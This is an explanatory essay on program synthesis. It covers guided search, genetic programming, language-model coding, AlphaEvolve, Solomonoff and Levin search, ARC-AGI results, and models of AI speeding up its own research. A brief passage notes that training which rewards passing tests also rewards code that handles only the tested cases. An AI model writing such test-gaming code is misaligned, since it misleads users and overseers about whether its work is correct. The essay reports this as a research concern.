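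Small flaws in such a guide can waste a lot of searching. Probe, for example, rounds costs to whole numbers. In Ameen and Lelis's example, joining 1000 to 1000 costs 33.92 and joining 1 to 2 costs 34.22, but both round to 34, so the search no longer ranks the better one first. Their algorithm keeps the fractions. With the same cost functions, it did at least as well as Probe and Bustle, and it solved more problems when the language was large.

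Neural networks that write a program from beginning to end also get little feedback while they are still writing, because a synthesizer can usually run only complete programs (*Type-driven Neural Programming by Example*, a 2020 master's thesis from the University of Amsterdam). Building up from small programs avoids this problem, because every piece is a complete program that can run.

### Breeding programs

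Genetic programming imitates evolution. It starts with a population of random programs, scores them on a set of examples, and makes the next generation from altered copies of the better ones. It needs the examples, but not a description of the task or a proof.

*GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis* (Hernandez, Saini and colleagues, 2025) tested a system called PushGP. With a population of 1,000 programs and up to 1,200 generations, a single run could try about 1.2 million programs. PushGP chooses parents by comparing programs on individual examples rather than by total score, so a program that handles one unusual case well can have descendants even if it does badly elsewhere.

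The method fails when the score doesn't show which programs are closer to correct. Most random changes damage a working program, and a program that needs only one correction may score no better than a hopeless one. PushGP also doesn't draw on how people write software, so it has to rediscover common techniques in every run.

### Drafting code with a language model

A language model learns to predict what comes next in existing text, and if that text includes enough code, the model acquires knowledge of programming. Hernandez and colleagues describe Codex, the ancestor of the programming assistant GitHub Copilot, which learned from 159 gigabytes of code in 54 million public repositories. Users can describe the program they want in ordinary language, and the model's search space is essentially anything a person might type.

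With a guide this strong, most of the search is unnecessary. If a program has 1,000 steps and the model makes an acceptable choice 99% of the time, about one draft in 23,000 will be right (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). At 99.9%, more than one in three will be right. The steps aren't independent, and a good programmer can recover from a bad one, but the calculation shows how a small gain in reliability can make much longer programs feasible.

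Running the code adds a second kind of guidance. Hernandez and colleagues tested a language model that wrote a correct program for a task called Luhn in 7 of 100 attempts. At that rate, 30 drafts would have an 89% chance (1 − 0.93³⁰) of including at least one correct program, which someone could find by running tests that reject every wrong draft. A model can also read the error messages from a failed draft and repair it. Developers use tests in training too, where reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to write the kind of code that passed.

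Hernandez and colleagues compared PushGP with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on 25 tasks from programming courses and coding competitions. They gave PushGP 200 examples of each task. GPT-4o got the same examples, a written description, or both. Each method had 100 attempts at every task, and an attempt succeeded only if the program was right on all the examples and on 2,000 unseen ones. The table shows successes per 100 attempts for five of the tasks.

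| Task | PushGP | GPT-4o, examples | GPT-4o, description | GPT-4o, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fizz Buzz | 82 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Coin Sums | 17 | 0 | 0 | 76 |
| Mastermind | 0 | 38 | 0 | 80 |
| Twitter | 56 | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| Snow Day | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tasks solved at least once, out of 25 | 17 | 15 | 13 | 18 |

GPT-4o solved 18 tasks and PushGP solved 17, but GPT-4o was usually much more reliable on the tasks that both could do. PushGP solved several of its tasks in only one of 100 runs. It also solved five tasks that GPT-4o never solved, so together they solved 23.

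On Coin Sums, GPT-4o failed every time with only the examples or only the description, but succeeded on 76 of 100 attempts when it had both. This is probably because the description explained the task's purpose and the examples showed the exact form of the answer. With 50 examples instead of 200, PushGP solved three fewer tasks, while GPT-4o with a description solved as many as before.

The comparison no longer shows which method is better. GPT-4o had to answer in one attempt, without running its code, and it is more than two years old. Models have become much better since then, and researchers now also use genetic programming to direct them.

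### Evolution with a language model making the changes

*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) points out that a language model can produce plausible code that fails when it runs, and that few new algorithms come from a single attempt. Evolutionary search keeps the best program so far and builds on it, using the language model to propose sensible changes instead of random ones.

Google DeepMind's FunSearch, described in *Nature* in January 2024, was one of the first systems to combine the two. *CodeEvolve* (2025), which introduces an open-source system of the same type, reports that FunSearch and another early system found new solutions that beat those designed by people.

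Google DeepMind (2025) announced a more general successor, AlphaEvolve, in May 2025. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains how it works. A person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, which is a program that scores other programs. AlphaEvolve puts selected earlier programs from its database into a prompt, and a language model suggests changes. The evaluator runs and scores each new version, and only the best correct programs go back into the database. AlphaEvolve also preserves some variety, for instance by evolving several separate populations, so that one early success doesn't crowd out the rest.

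The language model doesn't change during the search, as *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) explains. Only the stored programs improve. These programs can themselves be search methods. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), mathematicians and AI researchers mostly used AlphaEvolve to evolve programs that look for mathematical objects. The language model, which takes a lot of computing power to run, then has to devise a good search method only once, and an ordinary computer can carry out the search with much less.

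AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (grids of numbers) using 48 multiplications when the entries are complex numbers. The textbook method takes 64, and a shortcut that Volker Strassen found in 1969 takes 49.

Saving one multiplication has a compounding effect on large matrices, because a large matrix can be split into a 4 × 4 grid of smaller matrices, each of which can be split the same way. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the method applies at six levels, so it needs 48⁶ multiplications instead of 49⁶, about 12% fewer. The practical benefit is less certain. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) presents a version that also works for ordinary real numbers and needs 204 other operations, such as additions, but it reports no measured gain in running time.

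AlphaEvolve has also contributed to a more theoretical question about matrices, which is to find the smallest exponent ω for which two n × n matrices can be multiplied in roughly n^ω operations when n is very large. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) lowers the best upper bound on ω to 2.371177. The bound was 2.376 in 1990, and most improvements since then have been about as small as this one. AlphaEvolve helped to design a better optimization algorithm for a problem that mathematicians had already set up. According to the paper, larger improvements will probably need new mathematical ideas.

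AlphaEvolve also found a better way to schedule tasks on Google's own computers, which, according to Google Cloud, continuously recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. It sped up an important piece of code in the training of Google's Gemini models by 23%, which shortened the training by 1%, so the code must have accounted for only about a twentieth of the training time. A 1% saving is worth a lot of money at Google's scale, but it would hardly change the date of human-level machine intelligence unless many such savings added up.

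Later systems use the language model for more of the work. In *AgenticEvolve* (2026), persistent agents design and run experiments as part of the search. All these systems still need a score to decide which programs to keep. Google DeepMind describes AlphaEvolve as most helpful in areas where progress "can be clearly and systematically measured". Matrix multiplication is close to ideal because a computer can check exactly whether a method is correct and then count its multiplications.

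### From several decades to eight years

*Recent Advances in Neural Program Synthesis* (Kant, 2018) describes hypothetical systems that could debug, reorganize, translate and write code without human effort. A complete synthesizer could also do mathematics, by running a program called PROVEORDISPROVE on any statement. Kant thought results of that magnitude would probably take several decades.

Caution was reasonable at the time. Neural networks had succeeded with images and sound, where a small change in the input usually makes little difference, but one wrong symbol can ruin a program. Many of the networks in Kant's survey also learned to imitate a program without writing one down, so nobody could inspect their method, and they tended to fail on inputs much larger than those in their training. Language models avoid that problem by writing programs as text, which people can read and computers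 can run.

Much of what Kant described arrived within eight years. By the end of 2025, AI could make most of the repairs in SWE-bench Verified, where a repair counts only if the project's tests pass, and solve about half of the harder competition problems in LiveCodeBench Pro. Since then it has moved on to some software tasks that take a person a working week, and to open problems in mathematics.

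Kant's vision has only partly come true. Logicians proved in the 1930s that no program can settle every mathematical statement, so a completely general PROVEORDISPROVE is impossible. People also still direct and check much of the work of programming. But "several decades" was far too long an estimate for most of the list. Kant was more accurate in expecting that neither neural networks nor symbolic methods would be enough alone, since today's systems use a neural network to propose code and ordinary software to run and check it.

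### Programs that pass every test and are still wrong

Better search does not remove the problem of saying what the program should do. Kant gives the example of someone who sees the pairs (3, 9), (5, 25) and (9, 81) and has to work out the rule. Squaring the number is the obvious answer. But the formula

x² + (x − 3)(x − 5)(x − 9)

fits all three pairs as well, and for 10 it gives 135 instead of 100. Adding the pair (10, 100) rules out that formula but not the one with an extra factor of (x − 10). However many pairs there are, infinitely many wrong formulas fit them.

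The same thing happens with practical tasks. Gulwani describes a user on an Excel forum who wanted to extract codes such as 865-000-0000 from rows of messy text. An expert first suggested taking the 12 characters after a square bracket, which worked until a row had no bracket. The next suggestion was to find the first hyphen and take the characters around it, but in another row the first hyphen was in a name. The third program looked for three characters, a hyphen, three characters, a hyphen and four characters. The user was satisfied, although nobody had established whether the characters had to be digits. Gulwani and colleagues say that Flash Fill's language may contain millions of programs that fit the single example of turning "John Smith" into "Smith, J.", most of which don't do what the user wants.

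More tests help, but even a large number can miss rare errors. A program that is wrong on one input in 1,000 has a 14% chance of passing 2,000 random tests. If it is wrong on one in 10,000, the chance is 82%. Programmers therefore add tests for unusual cases, as the designers of the tasks in Hernandez and colleagues' comparison did, but they can add them only for cases they think of.

A more powerful search can find more wrong programs that pass the tests. If one wrong program in a million passes by accident, a search through 1,000 candidates will probably not find one, but a search through a billion will find about a thousand. This is less of a problem for language models than for blind search, because most of what they write resembles code that people wrote for a purpose. But training that rewards a model for passing tests also rewards it for writing code that handles only the tested cases.

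Even users who are willing to write a complete specification often can't. Gulwani and colleagues observe that people often don't know everything they want from a program until they start working with a programmer or a synthesizer. For large projects, these researchers treat synthesis as a problem of communication between people and computers as much as one of search.

Formal proof is becoming more practical as AI gets better at mathematics, and it can rule out errors that no test would catch. But a proof shows only that a program meets its specification. If someone specifies that a sorting program's output must be in order, but forgets to require that it be a permutation of the input, a computer can prove that a program that always returns an empty list is correct.

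## Searching for programs as a direct route to human-level intelligence

Searching for a program with human-level intelligence requires a specification, but nobody can write down everything such a program should do. In the early 1960s, Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 estimated dates for the stages of AI, suggested that a learner could use its own experience as the specification. The learner searches for a program that reproduces everything observed so far, then runs it further to predict what comes next.

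### The argument

The argument begins with the claim that for any skill a person can learn, some program has the same skill. Most AI researchers accept this because the brain is a physical system and computers can in principle simulate physical systems. But the claim leaves open how long the program is, which matters more than whether it exists.

The argument then treats learning as finding a short program that fits experience. A child who can add uses a short procedure rather than a memorized list of sums, so she can also get the right answer for sums she hasn't seen. The program has to be short because a long one could fit the observations perfectly by listing them, yet predict nothing.

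If both claims are right, a system that could find short programs for any kind of experience could learn any skill, and would be a general intelligence. It could also predict the results of different actions and choose the best one. Marcus Hutter worked out the mathematics of such an agent around 2000 and called it AIXI. Researchers would not need to solve vision, language and planning separately, and the date of human-level machine intelligence would depend on when they solved this one search problem.

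Developers could run a good program-search system once to find an intelligent program. Or they could run it on each new problem to find a small program that solves it, in which case the intelligence would be in the search system itself. Nearly all practical work takes the second approach.

### Preferring short programs

Solomonoff gave every program a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is its length in bits. A 20-bit program therefore has 1,024 times the weight of a 30-bit program. The probability of a series of observations x is the total weight of all programs p whose output begins with x:

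M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)).

To make a prediction, the learner discards every program that disagrees with the observations and adds up the weights of the rest. This weighting addresses Kant's puzzle, in which infinitely many formulas besides squaring fit the same pairs of numbers. If a rival formula takes 40 more bits to write, squaring gets about a trillion times as much weight.

Solomonoff proved that this method learns quickly. Suppose a program of K bits produces an endless series of 0s and 1s, and the learner predicts each digit in turn. Its error on each digit is 1 minus the probability it assigned to the correct one. The squares of these errors over the whole series add up to at most about 0.35K, or 35 for a 100-bit program.

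No computer can calculate the weights exactly, because some programs run forever without producing the next digit and no general method can identify them all. The lengths also depend on the programming language, but changing the language alters them by at most a fixed number of bits.

### What universal search costs

In 1973 Leonid Levin found a way to search without knowing which programs will stop. His universal search applies to problems whose answers a computer can check. It runs all programs side by side and gives a program of ℓ bits a share of 2^(−ℓ) of the time. A three-bit program gets one-eighth of the time, so if it needs eight steps to solve the problem, the search takes about 64 steps. In general, if the program needs t steps,

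cost ≈ 2^ℓ × t.

Finding a 30-bit program that runs for 1,000 steps takes about 10⁹ × 10³, or 10¹², steps. A computer that performs a billion steps a second needs about 17 minutes. Finding a 100-bit program with the same running time takes about 10³³ steps, and a computer a billion times faster would need 32 million years.

Levin's search is guaranteed to be at most a constant factor slower than the best program for a problem, and this factor doesn't grow with the size of the problem. But the factor is about 10³⁰ for a 100-bit program, which is only about 12 characters of text. Even the 10⁴¹ operations that Cotra attributed to all of evolution would cover only programs of up to about 126 bits, if each ran for 1,000 steps. Evolution produced the human brain from a genome of about six billion bits, so it cannot have worked like a blind search. It had no advance information about which changes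 would help, but it preserved partial successes because animals with slightly better brains survived more often.

A learned guide can shorten the search by giving likely programs a larger share of the time. If the right program runs for t steps and gets a share P, the search takes about t/P steps. When t is 1,000, raising P from 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to 2⁻³⁰ reduces the search from about 10³³ steps to 10¹², as if the program had become 70 bits shorter. A language model that writes a program in 1,000 steps, and is right 99% of the time at each one, gives the right program a share of about 2^(−14.5). It would find the program in about 23,000 attempts on average, fewer than a blind search needs to find two 8-bit characters.

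So the date depends mostly on how well the search is guided. If the computing power available for search doubled every year, each bit of guidance, which halves the search, would let us find a given program a year sooner.

### Attempts to supply the guidance

In 2002, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, a version of universal search that can reuse programs that solved earlier problems. After training on simpler patterns, it found a program for the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. The program solved the puzzle with 30 disks, which takes more than a billion moves.

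In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that looks for improvements. It makes a change only after proving that the change will increase its expected future reward. The difficulty is finding the proofs, as it was for deductive synthesis, and the benefit of a useful change to complicated software can rarely be proved.

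Researchers at Sakana AI and the University of British Columbia replaced the proofs with tests in 2025. Their Darwin Gödel Machine edits the software that surrounds a language model and keeps versions that perform well. Its success rate on a set of software repair tasks rose from 20% to 50%. The machine improved how it used the language model, which other people had trained, but didn't change the model itself.

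DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues introduced in 2020, builds its own programming language as it learns. It alternates between three activities:

- It searches for programs that solve a set of tasks, with a neural network suggesting which pieces to try.
- It looks for code that recurs in the solutions and adds it to a library as a single new piece.
- It trains the neural network on past solutions and on made-up tasks, which it creates by running random programs from the library.

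A library gives the search more pieces to choose from at each step but reduces the number of steps. Suppose a program takes 30 steps with ten choices at each, which gives 10³⁰ possibilities. If a library of 20 pieces shortens the program to six steps, only 64 million possibilities remain. DreamCoder learned to sort lists in this way. Its designers estimated that a blind search using only the original pieces would have taken more than 10⁷² years.

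DreamCoder still needed people to choose its initial building blocks and supply suitable tasks. It also had to solve some tasks before it could add anything to its library, so it could get stuck at the start of a difficult subject.

François Chollet, the creator of the software library Keras, made the best-known case for combining search with deep learning. Hugging Face's *Could Program Synthesis Unlock AGI?* traces it to a 2019 paper in which he argued that deep learning was weak at reasoning and generalization. A system that writes a small program for each new task could adapt to tasks unlike those in its training. Search alone would be far too slow, so a neural network would have to suggest where to look. A chess player similarly uses intuition to pick out two or three promising moves and calculation to decide between them.

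Knoop and Chollet (2024) wrote in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* that "deep learning is not enough." Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, started a company called Ndea with Chollet in January 2025 to pursue this combination. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Ndea's first focus was "deep learning-guided program synthesis" and that its goal was an AGI that could invent and adapt on its own.

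### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet also designed a test, ARC-AGI-1, of the ability he thought deep learning lacked. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and then apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 has harder puzzles of the same kind. Both tests are easy for people. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the annual competition based on the tests, two people scored 97% and 98% on the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle was solved by at least two untrained members of the public.

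ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of simple games without instructions. Players must work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and they score higher if they use fewer actions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, had about 500 members of the public play the games to set a human standard.

For several years, results on ARC-AGI-1 seemed to confirm Chollet's view. The best GPT models' scores rose from 0% in 2020 to only 5% in 2024, as Chollet noted in a statement quoted by Willison (2024). Then, less than two months after he and Knoop published their case, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing power. By March 2026, The Decoder described both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 as effectively saturated.

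The newest competition results came out on December 4, 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen's system, Fields Model, scored 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. Competition systems must run offline on limited hardware, so they can't use the largest commercial models.

Progress on ARC-AGI-3 was even faster. In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100%.

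That 100% score depends on the software that connects the model to the game. ARC Prize's standard version lets a model keep only the notes it writes down, while another version, the provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard version, behind Claude Fable 5.2 at 81.2%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with an adapter and 49.8% without one.

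| Test | System | How it works | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | o3 | General language model | 87.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2, private puzzles | Fields Model | Offline competition system | 91.25% |
| ARC-AGI-2, public leaderboard | Simon Frieder's system | Language model that writes and tests programs | 87.22% |
| ARC-AGI-2, public puzzles | AlexNot | Program search without a neural network | 13.33% |
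| ARC-AGI-3, provider adapter | GPT-6.2 Astra | General language model | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard version | Claude Fable 5.2 | General language model | 81.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3, competition | Tufa Labs | Offline competition system | 72.56% |
| ARC-AGI-3, public games | Tycho | Language model that writes a simulation of the game | 100% |

Scores on different sets of puzzles are not strictly comparable, and Tycho's developers reported their own result.

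### Programs or language models

Knoop and Chollet's critics can point out that the breakthroughs came from language models that large companies had built for general use. Scores rose most when those models improved. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from the summer of 2026, scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard setup, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% under the same conditions. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* recommends this comparison over the more widely quoted jump to 99.9%.

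Memory also made a large difference. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six once two settings let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense long records, neither of which involves searching for programs.

Search without a language model has done much worse. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, built AlexNot to test how well such search could perform. Guided by hand-written pattern detectors, it evolves programs that compress the puzzle's examples, broadly in line with Solomonoff's theory. It scored 13.33%, close to the third-best competition system of 2025, at about $0.000035 per puzzle. Combined with that year's winning neural system, it reached 31.53%, more than either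 scored alone but far below the systems of 2026.

Chollet's side replies that the successful language models now do what he recommended. When o3 appeared, he guessed that it was searching through chains of reasoning, which he regarded as programs in ordinary language, but OpenAI had not published enough about o3 for outsiders to check. The case is clearer for systems that write real code. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system in which several copies of an open language model each write and test programs for a grid puzzle, and another agent then inspects and revises their answers. In the games, Frieder's agents test guesses about the rules with a few moves at a time, and save confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files.

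Other strong entries work in a similar way. An agent called baseline1, listed on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, writes a Python simulation of the game, checks it against what has happened so far and uses it to plan. Its developer reports a score of 99.0% on the public games, at a cost of $400. Tufa Labs won a mid-2026 prize with a small language model that, ARC Prize says, treats each game "like an interactive coding problem".

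GPT-6 Astra does some of this without being told to. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a compact notation the model invented for its notes, in which "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" records two steps of a plan. When ARC Prize let the model run code, it wrote separate tools for each game. In a maze with guards, it first wrote a program for finding routes, then added one for combat and one for moving patrols, and used a fourth to compare its predictions with its observations. With the provider adapter but without code, it needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels.

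These examples show that good solvers often write programs, but not that writing programs makes them good. Another agent on the community leaderboard also plays by writing Python, and its developers report only 19.8%. In 2025, when models were weaker, two similar systems used a language model to evolve candidate solutions to ARC-AGI-2. The one that evolved Python programs scored 26.0%, while the one that evolved English instructions scored 29.4% but cost almost eight times as much. A program in Solomonoff's sense can be in any language that something can carry out, so English instructions arguably count. But if every chain of reasoning counts as a program, the claim that intelligence requires program search becomes very hard to test.

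A trained neural network is also a program, and training is a search for it. Levin's search shows only that a program failed, whereas training calculates how a small change to each of the network's billions of numbers would affect its errors. Developers have already used this method, which Solomonoff's and Levin's theories don't describe, to find very long programs with wide abilities.

Scale isn't the whole explanation either. In March 2026 the newest language models, though larger and trained on more text, still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 if they had to answer without reasoning first. Faisal reports that a network with only 76 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC, an entry that has no training before it sees a puzzle and looks for the shortest description of that puzzle alone, solved about 20% of the ARC-AGI-1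 evaluation puzzles. This result is direct, if modest, support for the idea that learning is compression.

Chollet predicted that search would need a learned guide, and the evidence fits that prediction better than it fits his doubts about where the guide would come from. Large language models turned out to be good enough guides, and companies made them so mainly by scaling them up and training them to reason.

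### Whether this route brings the date closer

People who favor program search have mostly argued that AI can't reach human-level intelligence without it. They seldom say how many years it would save. Knoop did talk about saving time when Ndea started, in remarks that SiliconANGLE quoted, but he meant that AGI, once it existed, would bring forward discoveries that would otherwise take "decades or even centuries".

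If scaling alone would have stalled, as Knoop and Chollet expected in 2024, a new method could have brought human-level intelligence forward by any number of years. Scaling and program search have since merged. Many of the AI systems behind the trends in time horizon and revenue already write programs, run them and learn from the errors, so forecasts that extend those trends include the benefit of program search. Subtracting more years for it would count that benefit twice, unless there is reason to expect the models that guide the search to improve faster than before.

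The ARC-AGI results are a reason to expect fast progress on problems where guesses can be checked. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 100% in about six months, although ARC Prize had expected the number of actions to keep distinguishing people from machines. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which let a player find out whether a guess is right. ARC Prize had warned at launch that a perfect score would not prove that AGI had arrived, and Knoop wrote after GPT-6 Astra's result that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

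HLMI has no such test. Solomonoff's specification is experience itself, which is enough for learning to predict. But a machine that predicts well still needs goals before it can run a company or choose a research project, and someone has to judge how well it did. That kind of feedback is slow and expensive. A search that needs a million attempts is practical in a game, but not when each attempt means running a company for a year. ARC Prize plans to release its next test, ARC-AGI-4, in early 2027, and will use it to find out whether AI can come up with new ideas as well as apply known ones.

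## How automated programming could speed up AI research itself

A program can speed up AI research just by helping someone find the next improvement. This is less demanding than a direct search for human-level intelligence, which needs some way to recognize it. I. J. Good gave the classic form of this argument in 1965, when he imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" (quoted in Eth and Davidson, 2025, *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*).

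Good's explosion, like the feedback in Solomonoff's equations, begins too late to bring the first human-level machine any sooner. Automated programming can start a similar loop while people still do much of the research. Faster coding lets researchers run experiments earlier and find better algorithms. These increase effective compute without more chips, so the next AI writes better code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company delegates a growing share of its AI development to AI. It also says that no system can yet design its own successor, and that this outcome is not inevitable.

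This loop can exist but be weak. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) measure each link in the loop by its elasticity, the percentage change in the output when the input rises by 1%. The strength of the loop is the product of these elasticities. If 1% better algorithms make AI 0.8% more capable, and 1% more capable AI finds improvements 0.5% faster, then 1% better algorithms speed up the search for further improvements by only 0.4%.

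### Coding is one part of research

Researchers choose an idea, design an experiment, run it and analyze the results. Coding comes mostly in the middle of this process. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes these stages and notes that AI benchmarks mainly cover software engineering and neglect coming up with ideas and deciding which to pursue.

If coding takes half of a researcher's time and every project needs the same mix of work as before, instantaneous coding makes research only twice as fast. Researchers can do better by changing the mix, for example by writing extra checks and analysis tools that were not worth the effort before.

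Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated how much this helps. He started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. His simplest formula is

U = M^β,

where M is the increase in code, β is the share of time that coding used to take, and U is the researcher's uplift. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, the uplift is √8, or 2.83.

The formula assumes that extra code can replace other work to a moderate degree, but Kwa found that changing this assumption hardly affects the uplift. If code is a poor replacement, researchers move their time to other tasks and may spend only 17% of it coding. To produce eight times as much code in that time, they must code about 23 times as fast, which frees many hours for the rest of the job, and their uplift is 2.75. If code is a good replacement, they might spend 83% of their time coding. They then need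 a speed-up of less than five to produce the same amount of code, and their uplift is 2.91.

The line count is a weaker part of the calculation, because AI may write more lines than a person would for the same purpose, and people may ask it for programs that barely help their research. Kwa's rough central figure is that AI code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be. In that case, real output has risen 4.4 times and the simple formula gives an uplift of 2.1. His final estimate is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding alone, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

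### From faster researchers to faster progress

Researchers improve AI's software, which here means everything except the hardware: algorithms, training methods, data and the tools around a model. Effective compute also grows because companies buy more and better chips, but faster research doesn't directly speed up those purchases.

Let h be the number of times hardware doubles in a year and s the number of times software doubles. Effective compute is the product of the two, so it doubles h + s times. To make the total grow twice as fast through software alone, software growth has to rise by a factor k such that

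h + ks = 2(h + s), which gives k = 2 + h/s.

If hardware doubles once a year and software doubles twice, effective compute doubles three times a year. Doubling that pace means six doublings a year. If hardware still provides only one, software must provide the other five, 2.5 times as many as before. If hardware and software initially grow equally fast, software must grow three times as fast to double the overall pace, so k is 3.

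*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a range of about 2.5 to 3 for this factor, k. Published growth rates allow a slightly wider range. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training computation has grown four- to fivefold a year and that algorithms have become three to ten times as efficient each year. If training computation grows 4.5-fold a year, k is 3.4 when algorithms become three times as efficient each year and 2.7 when they become ten times as efficient.

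Better software also takes more than labor, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, labor and experiments count equally, so software progress is proportional to

√(labor × experiments).

If the number of experiments stays the same, labor must increase by a factor of k² to make software progress k times as fast. For k between 2.5 and 3, labor must increase 6.25 to 9 times. Cotra widens this range to 4 to 9 times because she was reasoning from METR's assessment of Anthropic's pace that month, and both the size of the acceleration and AI's share in it were uncertain.

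That range is the uplift needed to start progressing twice as fast, but staying at that speed takes more. Each improvement takes more work than the last, and faster research uses up the easy ones sooner. Growth in hiring and chips was enough to offset this at the old pace, but that growth hasn't sped up much, so AI's contribution has to keep rising to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months of faster progress the necessary uplift would be perhaps tenfold, though she considers the figure very uncertain. That is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report.

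A tenfold uplift is a bigger change than having ten times as many staff, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. Cotra compares the uplift to a bubble in which every researcher lives through ten days for each day that passes outside.

The same model can be run the other way, to find the pace that a given uplift produces. An uplift of U multiplies software growth by √U, so the pace of progress is

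(h + s√U) / (h + s)

times the old one. The table leaves out the gradual loss of easy improvements.

| Uplift to labor | Software progress | Total, if hardware grows half as fast as software | Total, if they grow equally fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 times as fast | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 3.3 | 2.7 |

Even an uplift of 20, Kokotajlo's figure for an Automated Coder, would make overall progress only about three times as fast. In the spring of 2026, Todd similarly estimated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that a true uplift of 1.6 would make progress about 1.2 times as fast, and reported Anthropic's view that even an uplift of four would less than double its pace. Lifland and colleagues warn that a 1.7-fold speedup in progress does not mean employees have merely become 1.7 times as productive. On the formula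 above, that speedup requires an uplift of between four and six.

Kwa's version requires a smaller uplift. He uses a formula suggested by Ryan Greenblatt, with exponents of 0.55 for labor and 0.45 for computation, so a 3.5-fold uplift is enough to double the speed of research and development. Kwa compares this speed directly with the overall pace of AI progress, whereas Cotra also allows for the hardware growth that research doesn't affect. Eight times as much code gives a 2.83-fold uplift, which makes research 1.77 times as fast under Greenblatt's exponents. If that speedup applies only to software, total progress is 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast.

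### Why the loop may run down or run away

The calculations so far describe a single speed-up. Progress will keep accelerating only if AI researchers improve fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the problems. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with an imaginary laboratory that has a fixed stock of chips and one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AI researchers.

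If the next doubling takes six papers, the one after that takes 18, and the number keeps tripling, the doublings take two months, then three, then four and a half. Progress slows even though there are more researchers each time. But if each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the times shrink from two months to 1.5, then about 1.1, and the total never exceeds eight months, however many doublings there are.

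Eth and Davidson sum up the race in one number, r, which is how many times software doubles when the total research effort ever spent on it doubles. One more doubling of software therefore requires total effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), and the work for each doubling is larger than the work for the last by the same factor. Once AI does all the research, each doubling of software also doubles the research workforce, which halves the time. In the simplest model, each doubling therefore takes

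2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. The table shows the result if the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings | Unlimited doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 87 months | 27 years | Never |
| 1 | The same | 6 months | 5 years | Never |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 2 months | 38 months | Within 55 months |
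| 3 | 37% shorter | 3 days | 16 months | Within about 16 months |

Chips can do only so much however good the software is, so r must eventually fall and the doublings must end, although the formula lets them continue without limit. The table also assumes that twice as many researchers do twice as much in a month. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, drop that assumption, because researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's efforts and have to share computing power. In their version, each doubling takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last, where p is smaller when those problems are worse.

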